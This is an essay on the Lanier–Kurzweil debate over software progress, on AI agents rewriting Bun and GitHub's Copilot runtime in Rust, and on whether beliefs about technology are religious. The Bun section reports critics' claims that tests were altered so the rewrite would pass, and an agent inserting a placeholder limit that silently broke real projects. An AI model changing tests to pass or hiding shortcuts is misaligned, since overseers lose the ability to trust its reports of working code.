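Lanier wrote his postscript after he and Kurzweil spoke back to back at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier wondered whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the then-recent failures on Mars and conclude that space exploration was dying out, as Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue. The complaint about picking points counts against Kurzweil's lists of milestones but not against his figures for the price of computing. Kurzweil replied by asking whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than one from 2001.

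Lanier's dinosaur example is a better objection. For a long time many animals grew larger in a sort of arms race, and Lanier imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that its descendants would soon stand on their toes and touch the moon. Then the race stopped, and other races replaced it. Lanier thought the history of life was full of exponential processes like this one, each local and bounded.

Kurzweil answered that a larger body may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing clearly helps whoever buys it. That explains why people keep trying to make computers cheaper, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. For that he relied on his chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. For example, engineers turned to transistors when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep the vacuum inside. Engineers had found something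 each time, but Lanier was entitled to ask what happens when they don't.

Lanier also used a forecast from 1966 as an example. According to him, Time magazine predicted that by 2000 nobody in America would work for a living and every citizen would get a comfortable stipend in the mail. Time's *THE FUTURISTS* is milder. It cites one estimate that only 10% of the population would be working, down from 40% in 1966, and another that even families without work would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. It also warns that social and political changes are "far harder to forecast than technological ones", which Lanier doesn't mention.

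Even the milder forecast was badly wrong. Lanier found this odd, because technology and productivity did both keep growing exponentially. He suggested that it failed because people rejected nuclear power, stayed attached to cars and freeways, shared wealth more unequally and kept their work ethic. These reasons mostly concern what a society does with its machines. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who infers "nobody will do this job" from "machines will be able to do this job", but they are little evidence of whether machines will be able to do it. The essay that made the forecast also predicted that people would shop by video phone and call up the contents of libraries at home, and both predictions look respectable now. The sceptics it mentions thought remote shopping would fail because women like to get out of the house. Its forecast that mechanical arms would cook dinner by 2000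 was wrong.

### Engineer's pessimism

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he took from a colleague, Lucas Hendrich. Someone who works every day on a problem's difficulties may fail to see how fast the whole field is moving. Kurzweil recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome heard of a plan to finish it in fifteen years. At their pace it would take ten thousand years, but if the yearly output doubled every year, the genome would be finished in the fourteenth. People who struggled to add a few thousand computers a year to the early internet made the same mistake.

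This diagnosis explains how an expert can be wrong, and Lanier may have been wrong in this way, but it can't establish that he was. Kurzweil's examples depended on doubling, so he needed evidence that software was doubling too.

Kurzweil replied that complexity doesn't always make a program fragile, since software already landed aeroplanes and monitored patients in intensive care with very few breakdowns. To Lanier's complaint that old computers felt quicker, he answered that Lanier should try doing real work on one. He also pointed to speech recognition. In 1985, a program with a vocabulary of a thousand words cost $5,000 and needed three hours of training. In 2001, one with a hundred thousand words cost $50 and needed five minutes. That is ten thousand times as many words per dollar, or about thirteen doublings in sixteen years. But faster hardware must have supplied much of the gain, because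 Kurzweil's own estimate of software progress was far lower.

He based that estimate on forty years of writing programs. His teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more people would have needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three or four people working for three months is about ten, so the improvement is about fourteenfold. That fits the six-year doubling time he gave for software productivity. He gave a doubling time of one year for the price-performance of processors.

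At these rates, software productivity doubles about 4.2 times between 2001 and 2026 and grows about 18-fold, while hardware doubles 25 times and grows about 33 million-fold. Kurzweil had in effect accepted Lanier's contrast between the two and put numbers on it. If programmers had to write an artificial mind line by line, an 18-fold gain would cut a project of 10,000 programmer-years to about 550, and the hardware would be mostly idle until they finished.

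Kurzweil planned to develop the software using what he called self-organising methods, which engineers used in his own field of pattern recognition, rather than write it line by line. A neural network, for instance, adjusts its own connections in response to examples, and can behave in subtle ways that its designer didn't foresee. He argued that such methods add complexity to a system without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. He cited the brain as proof that a short design is enough. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would need about a million times as much. The rest comes from partly random growth and from contact with the world.

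Kurzweil also used the brain to answer the argument about growing computational demands. The brain works in real time, even though its connections are at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. Its methods, whatever they are, therefore can't require an impractical amount of computation, at least for a machine with enough circuits working in parallel.

Kurzweil proposed to copy those methods from the brain. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and a speech recogniser built on his models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and the software for human-level intelligence by around 2030.

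### What came instead

AI took a route that neither man described. To build the large networks of the 2020s, engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a network and a training procedure, then run it on enormous amounts of data. The abilities come from that training, not from handwritten code or a few hundred copied brain regions. This method turns computing power into ability fairly directly, so progress depends much more on the 33-million-fold gain in hardware than on the 18-fold gain in software. It doesn't need the full 33 million, since hardware doubling only every two years would still have improved nearly 6,000-fold since 2001.

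Kurzweil did better here. He had the right family of methods and the right reason to expect them to avoid the limits of hand-written code. He wrongly expected the decisive knowledge to come from the brain, although he did say that copying the brain wasn't the only route.

Lanier had singled out the neural network that grows with Moore's law as an example of wishful thinking. One can defend him by counting the methods for training such large networks as the "unforeseen intellectual achievements" he had allowed for. That defence works for his careful sentence about Moore's law, but not for his bolder claim that computers would not become virtuoso engineers if the last half-century of software was any guide to the next. Lanier, who came up with the Kurzweilosaurus, was himself extrapolating a trend, and it broke about halfway through the half-century he was forecasting.

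### Old programs in a new language

In April 2000, the year of Lanier's manifesto, the programmer Joel Spolsky warned software companies never to rewrite their code from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites the warning and lists five companies that have since ignored it: Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun. Spolsky's rule and Lanier's lock-in both rest on the fact that replacing old code used to take more work than it was worth.

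Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory themselves. Releasing it too early or twice may crash the program, and forgetting to release it leaks memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it by hand and could fix or add nothing else during that time, so they would never have done it that way.

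Sumner did it in 11 days with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three files before moving on to all 1,448. Within two minutes of starting the full run, the agents were undoing one another's work, and he had to ban the commands responsible. At the peak, about 64 agents produced 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The agents then fixed compiler errors and test failures until everything passed on all six platforms. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices.

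Going from three engineer-years to 11 days of one engineer's time is a gain of about a hundredfold. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years, that gain would have taken forty years. The new version fixed 128 bugs, and in one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaints that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, and that new faults were appearing. Sumner says that no test was skipped or deleted, which doesn't quite answer the first complaint. But there was an innocent reason to change at least one test, which required an error when Bun read text nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version read such text without trouble. The critics were right about new faults. Sumner counts 19, all since fixed.

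Two of the 19 are the kind of problem Lanier's essay describes. In Zig, a certain kind of check runs in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is removed from the released version, along with any work inside it. As a result, a line that looked almost the same in both languages silently stopped working. The other case was a shortcut, which Lanier had suspected non-human programmers might take too. An agent used a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048, and left a comment that it would be dealt with in a later phase. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit.

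Claude Code, the tool programmers use to direct Claude, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. It starts 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change otherwise. So a neural network has rewritten part of the software its own tools run on. An engineer supervised it and it followed an existing design, but this is still very close to the scenario Lanier dismissed.

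GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, moved the program that runs its Copilot agents to Rust more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes an 800,000-line rewrite that nobody could have afforded before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and cost about $120,000 in computing, or 15 cents a line. Jovanović objects to headlines that credited a single engineer, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that the team kept releasing new versions during the rewrite, which it divided into 128 batches. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all the lines.

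Translations are an especially favourable case because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks, were written in a third language, so they could be run against both versions. In a smaller port that Willison (2026) quotes, a developer required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, and got 25,000 lines in two weeks with no regressions. Agents can also write new programs. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a new product of about a million lines, all written by agents, in roughly a tenth of the time that people would have needed. That tenfold gain is much smaller than Sumner's hundredfold gain. These are only two projects, and engineers' estimates of work they didn't do are rough, but one would expect a smaller gain where there is no original to copy.

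Tests try only some of the inputs a program might receive. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Lanier had called reliable, modifiable software for complex tasks "essentially impossible". A proof guarantees only the property that somebody thought to state, but within that limit the software is about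 as far from brittle as software gets.

### Where brittleness and bottlenecks remain

Brittleness has partly moved from programs into the models that write them. Kelly and colleagues (2026), at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. A model may answer a question correctly and later get a reworded version wrong, whereas ordinary software that fails on an input usually fails on it every time, so a programmer can find the fault.

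A few per cent matters a great deal in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and nothing catches them, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Agents finish much longer jobs than that because compilers, tests and reviewers catch errors, which is why Sumner's million checks mattered as much as his 64 agents. Errors are more likely to go uncaught in work that lacks such checks. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

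Lanier's planet of helpdesks has also turned out differently, with agents now doing much of the upkeep he thought would occupy everyone. For example, when an automatic testing program finds a fault in how Bun reads files, it sends it to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. But people still decide what to accept, and OpenAI's engineers call human time and attention their one truly scarce resource.

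Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. This is the kind of bottleneck Lanier found in his laptop, where one part of a system improves faster than the parts around it.

A simple model shows how both figures can be true. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Total time then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the same people can make 30% more releases. If writing code took no time, they could still make only 56% more. The studies don't establish that the share is 36%, and that 56% limit rises once AI takes over some of the testing, reviewing and planning.

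The same calculation applies to the loop in which AI designs better AI. If programming were a third of the work of AI research, instant programming would make the research only one and a half times as fast. Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion therefore has to say when machines will take over the other two-thirds, including choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

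## What makes a belief about technology religious

Besides his argument about software, Lanier complained that his colleagues had slid from humble science into dogmatic religion. Critics have repeated the complaint ever since without agreeing on what "religion" means. They use the word in at least four senses, and a belief can be religious in one sense but not in the others.

In the plainest sense, a belief is religious if its content includes the things religions are about, such as a higher being, life after death or an end to history. Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, mostly uses this sense in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three in popular books about robots.

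A belief is religious in function if it does for its holder what religion does for other people, whether or not it mentions a god. It may give meaning or comfort, or become what the theologian Paul Tillich called an "ultimate concern", the thing that matters most to a person. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) cites a roughly similar definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, that religion is how people negotiate what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman.

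Social form is how believers behave towards one another, so a belief can be religious in this sense only if a group holds it. Religious movements have prophets, converts and heretics. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) reproduces a longer list that the New Testament scholar Dale Allison compiled for movements that expect the end of the present age. The list includes a charismatic leader, a fresh revelation, broken taboos, members who treat one another as kin, and a way of interpreting disappointed expectations.

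Finally, a belief can be religious by descent, if it grew out of an older religious one. The word "goodbye" comes from "God be with you", though most people who say it aren't praying. In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci writes that the salvation promised by science and technology "has its roots in Christian theology".

### Noble's case for descent

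The historian David Noble went further than Geraci. In *The Religion of Technology* (1999, first published in 1997), he warned readers not to take his title as a metaphor. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011), he says he means "literally and historically" that technology and religion evolved together. He denies that he is calling technology a religion because it inspires awe or has its own clerics and articles of faith, so his case rests on the historical record rather than on function or social form.

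Noble's account starts in the ninth century. Earlier churchmen had seen the useful arts as a distraction from the spirit, or at best a consolation for fallen humanity. At the court of Charles the Bald, the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that these arts link people with God, because practising them could recover some of what Adam lost in the Fall. Noble follows this idea through monasteries with watermills and clocks, then through Roger Bacon, Francis Bacon and Newton, and into four modern projects: nuclear weapons, space flight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

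Noble's evidence is stronger for some modern projects than for others. Felix Stalder, who reviewed the book for the Canadian Journal of Communication, thought the space programme provided plenty of material. Buzz Aldrin, for example, took communion on the Moon, using a kit from his pastor. Stalder found the chapter on the atomic bomb the weakest, because a wartime government planned the bomb centrally, which left little room for other motives. On AI, Noble notes with amusement that John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all believed they were descended from Rabbi Loew of Prague, who according to legend brought a clay figure to life. Their belief about their ancestry doesn't show that their work had religious origins, as Noble's argument requires.

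Noble cites plenty of inventors who said they were doing God's work, but he has more trouble showing that they would have acted differently without that belief. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' “The Religion of Technology”*, Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspects that people wanted better tools anyway and justified them afterwards with whatever reasons their culture supplied. In Christian Europe those reasons were Christian, and an inventor who gave no pious reason risked being accused of worldliness or even magic.

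Japan offers a rough test. If Barnes is right, people elsewhere should bless the same machines in the name of a different religion, and in Japan they did. Geraci reports that Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories installed their first robots, and that workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. These cases show, as Geraci argues, that religion shapes how a society receives technology. But Japan built many robots without any doctrine about recovering Adam's knowledge, which fits Barnes better than Noble. The test is only rough because Japan learned much of its industrial technology from the West.

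Some particular ideas may still have a religious ancestor. In a 2017 Guardian essay, Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who left Bible school and lost her faith, proposes a much shorter lineage. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov argued that people should resurrect the dead themselves, through knowledge and shared labour. In 1949, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed that a global network of machines would merge human minds and carry them to God. His friend Julian Huxley, a secular biologist, adopted many of these ideas but left out God, and called the result "Transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture.

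A claim that one belief descends from another needs this sort of evidence, with named people who knew one another and a record of what one took from the other. Such evidence is far stronger than a general resemblance between heaven and cyberspace, but it covers much less, because it links the earlier belief to the hope of transcending the human body and not to computers.

### Resurrection and the pattern

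Geraci worked mostly by close reading, comparing four books (Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*) with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil and the righteous will receive angelic bodies in a new kingdom. In Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer because they learn slowly, forget quickly and die, but evolution will soon overcome these limits and uploaded minds will live in cyberspace, where they can also bring back the dead.

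Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas closely parallel ancient religious writing, and Kurzweil makes the parallel easier to draw by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion. But they put evolution in the place of God, and they want only to overcome the limits of the body, whereas the ancient writers expected the wicked to be judged and punished. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He thinks one can see in hindsight how the desire arose, but many other origins could look plausible in hindsight too.

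He also promoted a survey on a robotics website, and 30% of the robot enthusiasts who responded said they had read at least one of these books. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Neither finding is strong evidence of what these people believe, since people read books they disagree with and hold opinions they never discuss at work.

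O'Gieblyn describes the belief from inside, which a survey can't do. Her Bible school divided history into eras and taught students that they were living in the next-to-last one, just before Christ's return. After she stopped believing this, she mourned the story more than she mourned God. In 2006 a bartender lent her *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which she carried everywhere and hid from other people. Kurzweil's epochs gave her a similar story, in which his readers were also living in the next-to-last one.

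She thinks Kurzweil's patternism satisfies the same longing as belief in the soul. In both, some essential core of a person can outlast the body. She also noticed that transhumanists had reopened a dispute among early Christians over whether only the soul would survive or the flesh would be resurrected too. Some transhumanists want to upload the mind, while others prefer to freeze and revive the whole body. In her view, they argue as though nobody had considered the question before.

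Patterns and souls differ in ways that matter. A technician could presumably run the same pattern on two machines at once, which raises a puzzle about personal identity that believers in souls don't ordinarily face. A pattern also survives only if somebody manages to copy it. In a later book, quoted in The Marginalian (2023), O'Gieblyn writes that "all the eternal questions have become engineering problems". Patternism is a philosophical view, but scanning a brain finely enough to copy it is an ordinary engineering problem, and one that may well have no solution.

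Becker approached the subject as a journalist, reading Kurzweil and interviewing chip designers, chemists and a neurobiologist about Kurzweil's predictions. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he writes of an "ideology of technological salvation". He thinks it attracts people because it turns every political and personal problem into a programming problem that a clever enough machine can solve. He finds the same wish in a 1950 Isaac Asimov story, where the machines that run the world economy "cannot, must not" make people unhappy. Some enthusiasts explain themselves in similar terms. Max More, who helped found the Extropian movement, said in 1994 that humanity has a deeply built-in need for transcendence and had until then lacked the technology to satisfy it.

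Becker also calls Kurzweil's work the latest entry in humanity's oldest fantasy. If the wish to escape death is that old, Kurzweil needn't have inherited it from Christianity. His father died when he was 22, and he has said that he began thinking about bringing back the dead soon afterwards. In 2024 he described a program that answers questions using his father's writings. When he asked it about the meaning of life, it answered "Love". The replies read like generic chatbot output, as Becker thinks, but Kurzweil said that using the program was very much like talking to his father. Many religions offer the bereaved this kind of comfort, and grief explains his wish for it at least as well as the influence of the Book of Revelation does.

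### The eschaton and the rapture of the nerds

Critics describe this kind of belief as "immanentizing the eschaton", a phrase they take from the German-American political philosopher Eric Voegelin. The eschaton is the final event of history, in which God settles everything. Orthodox Christianity teaches that it lies beyond ordinary history, and that people can hope for it but can't bring it about. To immanentize it is to place it inside the world. Writing in the middle of the twentieth century, Voegelin thought that Marxists and fascists had kept the structure of the Christian hope but expected a political movement that understood history to fulfil it.

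Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, applies this to Silicon Valley. He wrote shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him and put the odds of extinction this decade above ten per cent. Gilman argues that those who expect extinction and those who expect abundance share a view of history in which a few initiates oversee a technical process that will soon bring the last judgment.

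The comparison with religion fits the promise of abundance better than the warning. A last judgment is certain to come, and it separates the saved from the damned. Hubinger gave a probability that leaves survival possible, and extinction would kill everyone alike. Gilman also gives a secular explanation for why these people keep building what they fear. Each company expects a less careful rival to build it otherwise, which is how generals reason in an arms race. His better evidence is that some heads of AI companies see their missions in messianic terms, but that concerns how they see themselves, and their forecasts could still be correct.

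According to Religion News Service, Becker makes the related argument that predictions of doom and salvation serve the same interests. He may be right, but predictions can serve the same interests without being religious.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman in an interview that there is something to "the rapture of the nerds". Some evangelical Protestants expect the Rapture, an event in which Christ will suddenly take believers up from the earth. The phrase is older than the 2012 novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross to which Gilman traces it. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits Ken MacLeod, who used "the Rapture for nerds" dismissively in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Geraci quotes a similar joke from 2010, in which Lanier compared the Singularity books in computer science departments to the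 Rapture images in evangelical bookshops.

The joke works because the Rapture and the Singularity are both supposed to come soon and lift people out of their bodily lives. The comparison is weaker on who benefits, because the Rapture takes only believers, whereas Kurzweil expects the Singularity to also benefit people who thought he was talking nonsense.

Kelly, who is religious himself, finds it silly to claim that AI will either bring heaven on earth or kill everyone, with nothing in between. He expects slow, uneven improvement that creates new problems as it goes. He also thinks people can recognise a singularity only afterwards. He says language was one, and that nobody recognised it as it was happening.

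### Cohn's five marks

The British historian Norman Cohn's criteria for millenarian movements can help test whether a belief about technology is religious. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), he traced heretical and revolutionary prophets across northern and central Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. He used "millenarian" for movements that expect a salvation that is collective (the faithful enjoy it as a group), terrestrial (it happens on this earth), imminent (it comes both soon and suddenly), total (it brings perfection, not just improvement), and miraculous (supernatural agencies bring it about or help to).

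The table applies the marks to five cases. The forecast of automated AI research is invented but typical. It states that by the end of 2028 machines will do all the research that people now do at some leading laboratory.

| | Collective | Terrestrial | Imminent | Total | Miraculous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's merger and resurrection | Yes | Yes, then the whole cosmos | Soon, less clearly sudden | Yes | No |
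| Vinge's 1993 paper | Affects everyone, promises no rescue | Yes | Yes | Total change, not perfection | No |
| Automated AI research by 2028 | No | Yes | Soon | No | No |
| Marxism | Yes | Yes | In some versions | Yes | No |
| Warnings of nuclear war | Threatens everyone, promises no rescue | Yes | Possible at any time | Ruin, not perfection | No |

Marxism fits the collective mark well, since the victory of one class is supposed to free everyone. Kurzweil's salvation is also collective, but people have to do very little to reach it. In 2024 he told an audience in Texas that somebody there would absolutely live for five hundred years, and that they only had to survive until about 2029. Vinge and those who warn of nuclear war describe something that would happen to everyone, but it isn't a salvation. Vinge counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possibilities. If the research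 forecast came true, it might enrich a laboratory's shareholders, but it wouldn't save anybody.

The criterion that salvation happens on earth does little to separate these cases. Kurzweil's immortals eventually live as software, but their computers would be made of ordinary matter. Catherine Wessinger, whose definition of millennialism CenSAMM calls influential, accepts heavenly as well as earthly salvation.

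Imminence separates them a little more. Vinge is the clearest case, since he predicted a change that would begin within thirty years and might take "the blink of an eye". Kurzweil's date of 2045 was forty years away when he published it in *The Singularity Is Near*, and he expects to reach it along a smooth curve. Marxists have disagreed about whether the revolution was close. A nuclear war could start at any time, but people who warn of one don't usually predict a date. The research forecast is imminent only in the sense that its date is near, which is also true of a forecast of rain tomorrow.

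The mark of totality distinguishes these cases most clearly. Kurzweil promises an end to poverty, disease and unwanted death, followed by a universe that wakes up, though he expects some dangers to remain and further technology to counter them. The classless society is a comparable promise. Vinge predicts a total change but doesn't promise perfection. When people pressed him about what life would be like, he tended to answer, "Why do you think I called it the Singularity?" The research forecast describes a change in one occupation. Enormous consequences might follow, but they need a separate argument, and a person could accept the forecast and still expect the extra research to run into diminishing returns.

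None of the five is miraculous. In another version of his list, Cohn asked whether believers consciously regard the agency as supernatural, and Kurzweil regards the agency in his account as engineering. Becker objects, correctly, that nobody has demonstrated the nanotechnology on which the plan depends, but a machine that nobody knows how to build isn't a miracle, even if it never works.

Taken strictly, Cohn's definition excludes every case in the table, including Marxism, which he himself compared with medieval millenarianism on other grounds. According to *Norman Cohn* in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, Cohn saw in medieval prophets, Nazis and Leninists alike a belief in an elect destined to triumph, enemies with immense and frightening powers, a refusal to accept the limits of human nature, and prophecies that nobody may doubt. Kurzweil refuses to accept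 the limits of human nature and is very confident in his trend curves. But he describes no elect and no demonic enemy, and Cohn cared most about movements that want to purify the world by annihilating a category of people.

Later scholars have loosened the definition. Wessinger includes secular cases, such as groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials, and so does CenSAMM. If no miracle is required, millenarianism is the expectation of a total, imminent and collective transformation of life on earth. Kurzweil easily fits that definition, and so do Marxists who expect revolution soon. If the transformation doesn't have to be a salvation, Vinge's paper fits as well. A sober warning of nuclear war then comes very close to fitting too, even though the bombs exist and anyone can work out what they would do to a city.

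In Wessinger's account, "avertive" millennialism is the belief that people can prevent a great catastrophe by responding in the right way, and that this response can also bring collective salvation. The hope of salvation separates the category from ordinary warnings. A physicist who wants fewer missiles, for example, hopes for a world otherwise much like the present one. Some people who warn about AI do expect a paradise if humanity gets through the danger, and the category fits them, but it doesn't fit those who only want the danger to pass.

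### Money in 2036

In the summer of 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, first considered this as economics but concluded that it was eschatology, an idealised future in which the lion lies down with the lamb. He adds that the prediction suits Musk, who has cars, rockets and AI to sell. Preachers, he writes, have long told people that the millennium is coming and that they should therefore hand over their money now.

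Kahn says Musk was speaking to the Guardian, but the interviewer was Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. She laughed and suggested that investors who had just bought shares in Musk's company SpaceX might disagree. According to *Musk ogłasza koniec pracy i pieniędzy*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Musk answered that people need money to buy goods and services. He asked what money would be for if AI and robots supplied more than humanity can consume.

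The claim that money will become worthless is a weak economic argument. Robots can't make more beachfront in Malibu or a second original of a Rembrandt, so people would still need some way to decide who gets them. Musk is also not quite consistent about it. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, a reprint of The Economist's article, reports that he wants governments to issue people cheques, which would only help if money still had value. He also expects Britain to be engulfed in civil war within twenty years, so he isn't predicting universal peace, at least not soon.

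Kahn moves from "there is no particular reason to think this will happen" to "this is religion", but a prediction can be unfounded without being religious, as economists' predictions often are. Musk's claim does evoke a golden age, and it is collective, terrestrial, imminent and nearly total. But it also has a mechanism people can criticise and a date when they can check it. If most adults in 2036 still worry about the rent, it will have failed. So the claim is a forecast with millenarian content. Kahn's remark about preachers concerns the claim's function, and there he may well have a point, because a bad forecast can still comfort an audience and persuade it to give money.

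### Football and politics

The usual objection to the functional sense is that it is the easiest of the four to satisfy. A devoted football supporter goes to the same ground every week, sings with thousands of strangers and grieves with them when the team is relegated. The club gives her meaning, comfort and something to pass on to her children. Many people get as much from a political party. If religion is whatever does these things, then football and politics are religions, and calling belief in the Singularity religious doesn't distinguish it from them. In *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, a review of Noble's book, Scialabba complained that people now call almost anything a religion, including monetarism and vegetarianism.

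Some scholars accept the consequence. Chidester has written about the church of baseball and the fetish of Coca-Cola. He calls such things "authentic fakes" because they may be fraudulent as religions and still do what religions do, by giving people a community or a sense of transcendence. Geraci applies the term to the part of transhumanism that follows Moravec and Kurzweil. On this view, the supporter's devotion is one of the things the definition was supposed to help people notice, so it doesn't count against the definition.

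Others don't draw a sharp boundary. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of new religious movements, who argues that no single checklist can capture them all. Shipley instead asks how a thing comes to have authority for people, what meaning they find in it, and whether it gives them somewhere to belong. He applies these questions to chatbots, which some people now consult about grief and suffering. Max Weber wrote of charismatic authority, which a leader has because followers believe in his exceptional qualities. Shipley thinks a chatbot can acquire something like it, one user at a time.

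Both replies are reasonable, but they create a problem for the critic. If "religious" covers baseball, then calling a belief religious is hardly an accusation. And if what matters is what people do with a belief, the critic has to study the people who hold it. The sentence "machines will do most AI research by 2028" might console a lonely man, terrify his sister and give an accountant a figure for a spreadsheet. It has a religious function for the man, perhaps for his sister, and surely not for the accountant.

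### Which sense fits which belief

The hope of uploading the dead and living forever is religious in content on almost any account, except that it lacks a god. O'Gieblyn's experience shows that it also functions as a religion for at least some of the people who hold it. She traces transhumanism from Fedorov through Teilhard to Huxley, which makes it likely that the movement has religious origins, though a particular transhumanist may just not want to die. Patternism plays the role of the soul in this hope, but it is also a theory of personal identity that someone could hold without expecting to survive death.

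The idea that people may be living in a computer simulation is often discussed alongside the Singularity, and it most plainly includes a higher being. Nick Bostrom argued for this possibility in 2003 and compared the beings who would run the simulation to gods. Kahn writes that the paper "launches a religion", but Bostrom argued only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation becomes able to run such simulations, almost none that does wants to run them, or people almost certainly live in one. Still, O'Gieblyn at one point wondered whether she could pray to the simulators. The idea of an all-powerful creator who may grant an afterlife is religious, whatever the creator is made of.

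The intelligence explosion is a harder case. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a higher being of a sort, and he thought people needed one to survive. But he defined it by the work it could do, and the known sources of his argument are wartime codebreaking and Turing's remarks about thinking machines. O'Gieblyn describes Teilhard's merging of minds as an "intelligence explosion", but the phrase is Good's, and applying it to Teilhard, a Jesuit, doesn't show that he influenced Good. Vinge's version is more apocalyptic, because everything changes at once and nobody can foresee what comes after.

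A forecast of what machines will be able to do by a given date has no religious content, and it can be based on a chart of test results. It can still take on a religious function or social form if people organise their lives around it, follow a leader who announces it, or drive out those who doubt the date.

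## The communities that hold these views

People had formed groups around such forecasts before Lanier wrote about them, and members of different groups often know one another. The Extropians, one of the oldest groups, hoped that technology would lengthen life, raise intelligence and carry people into space. Members of their mailing list disagreed about Lanier's essay when they read it in the autumn of 2000. Alambar (2000), in *Cybernetic Totalism?*, called it a "hit piece" on more hopeful kinds of futurism. He had found the link on a newspaper's website, worried that many people would see it, and asked whether anyone was preparing a rebuttal.

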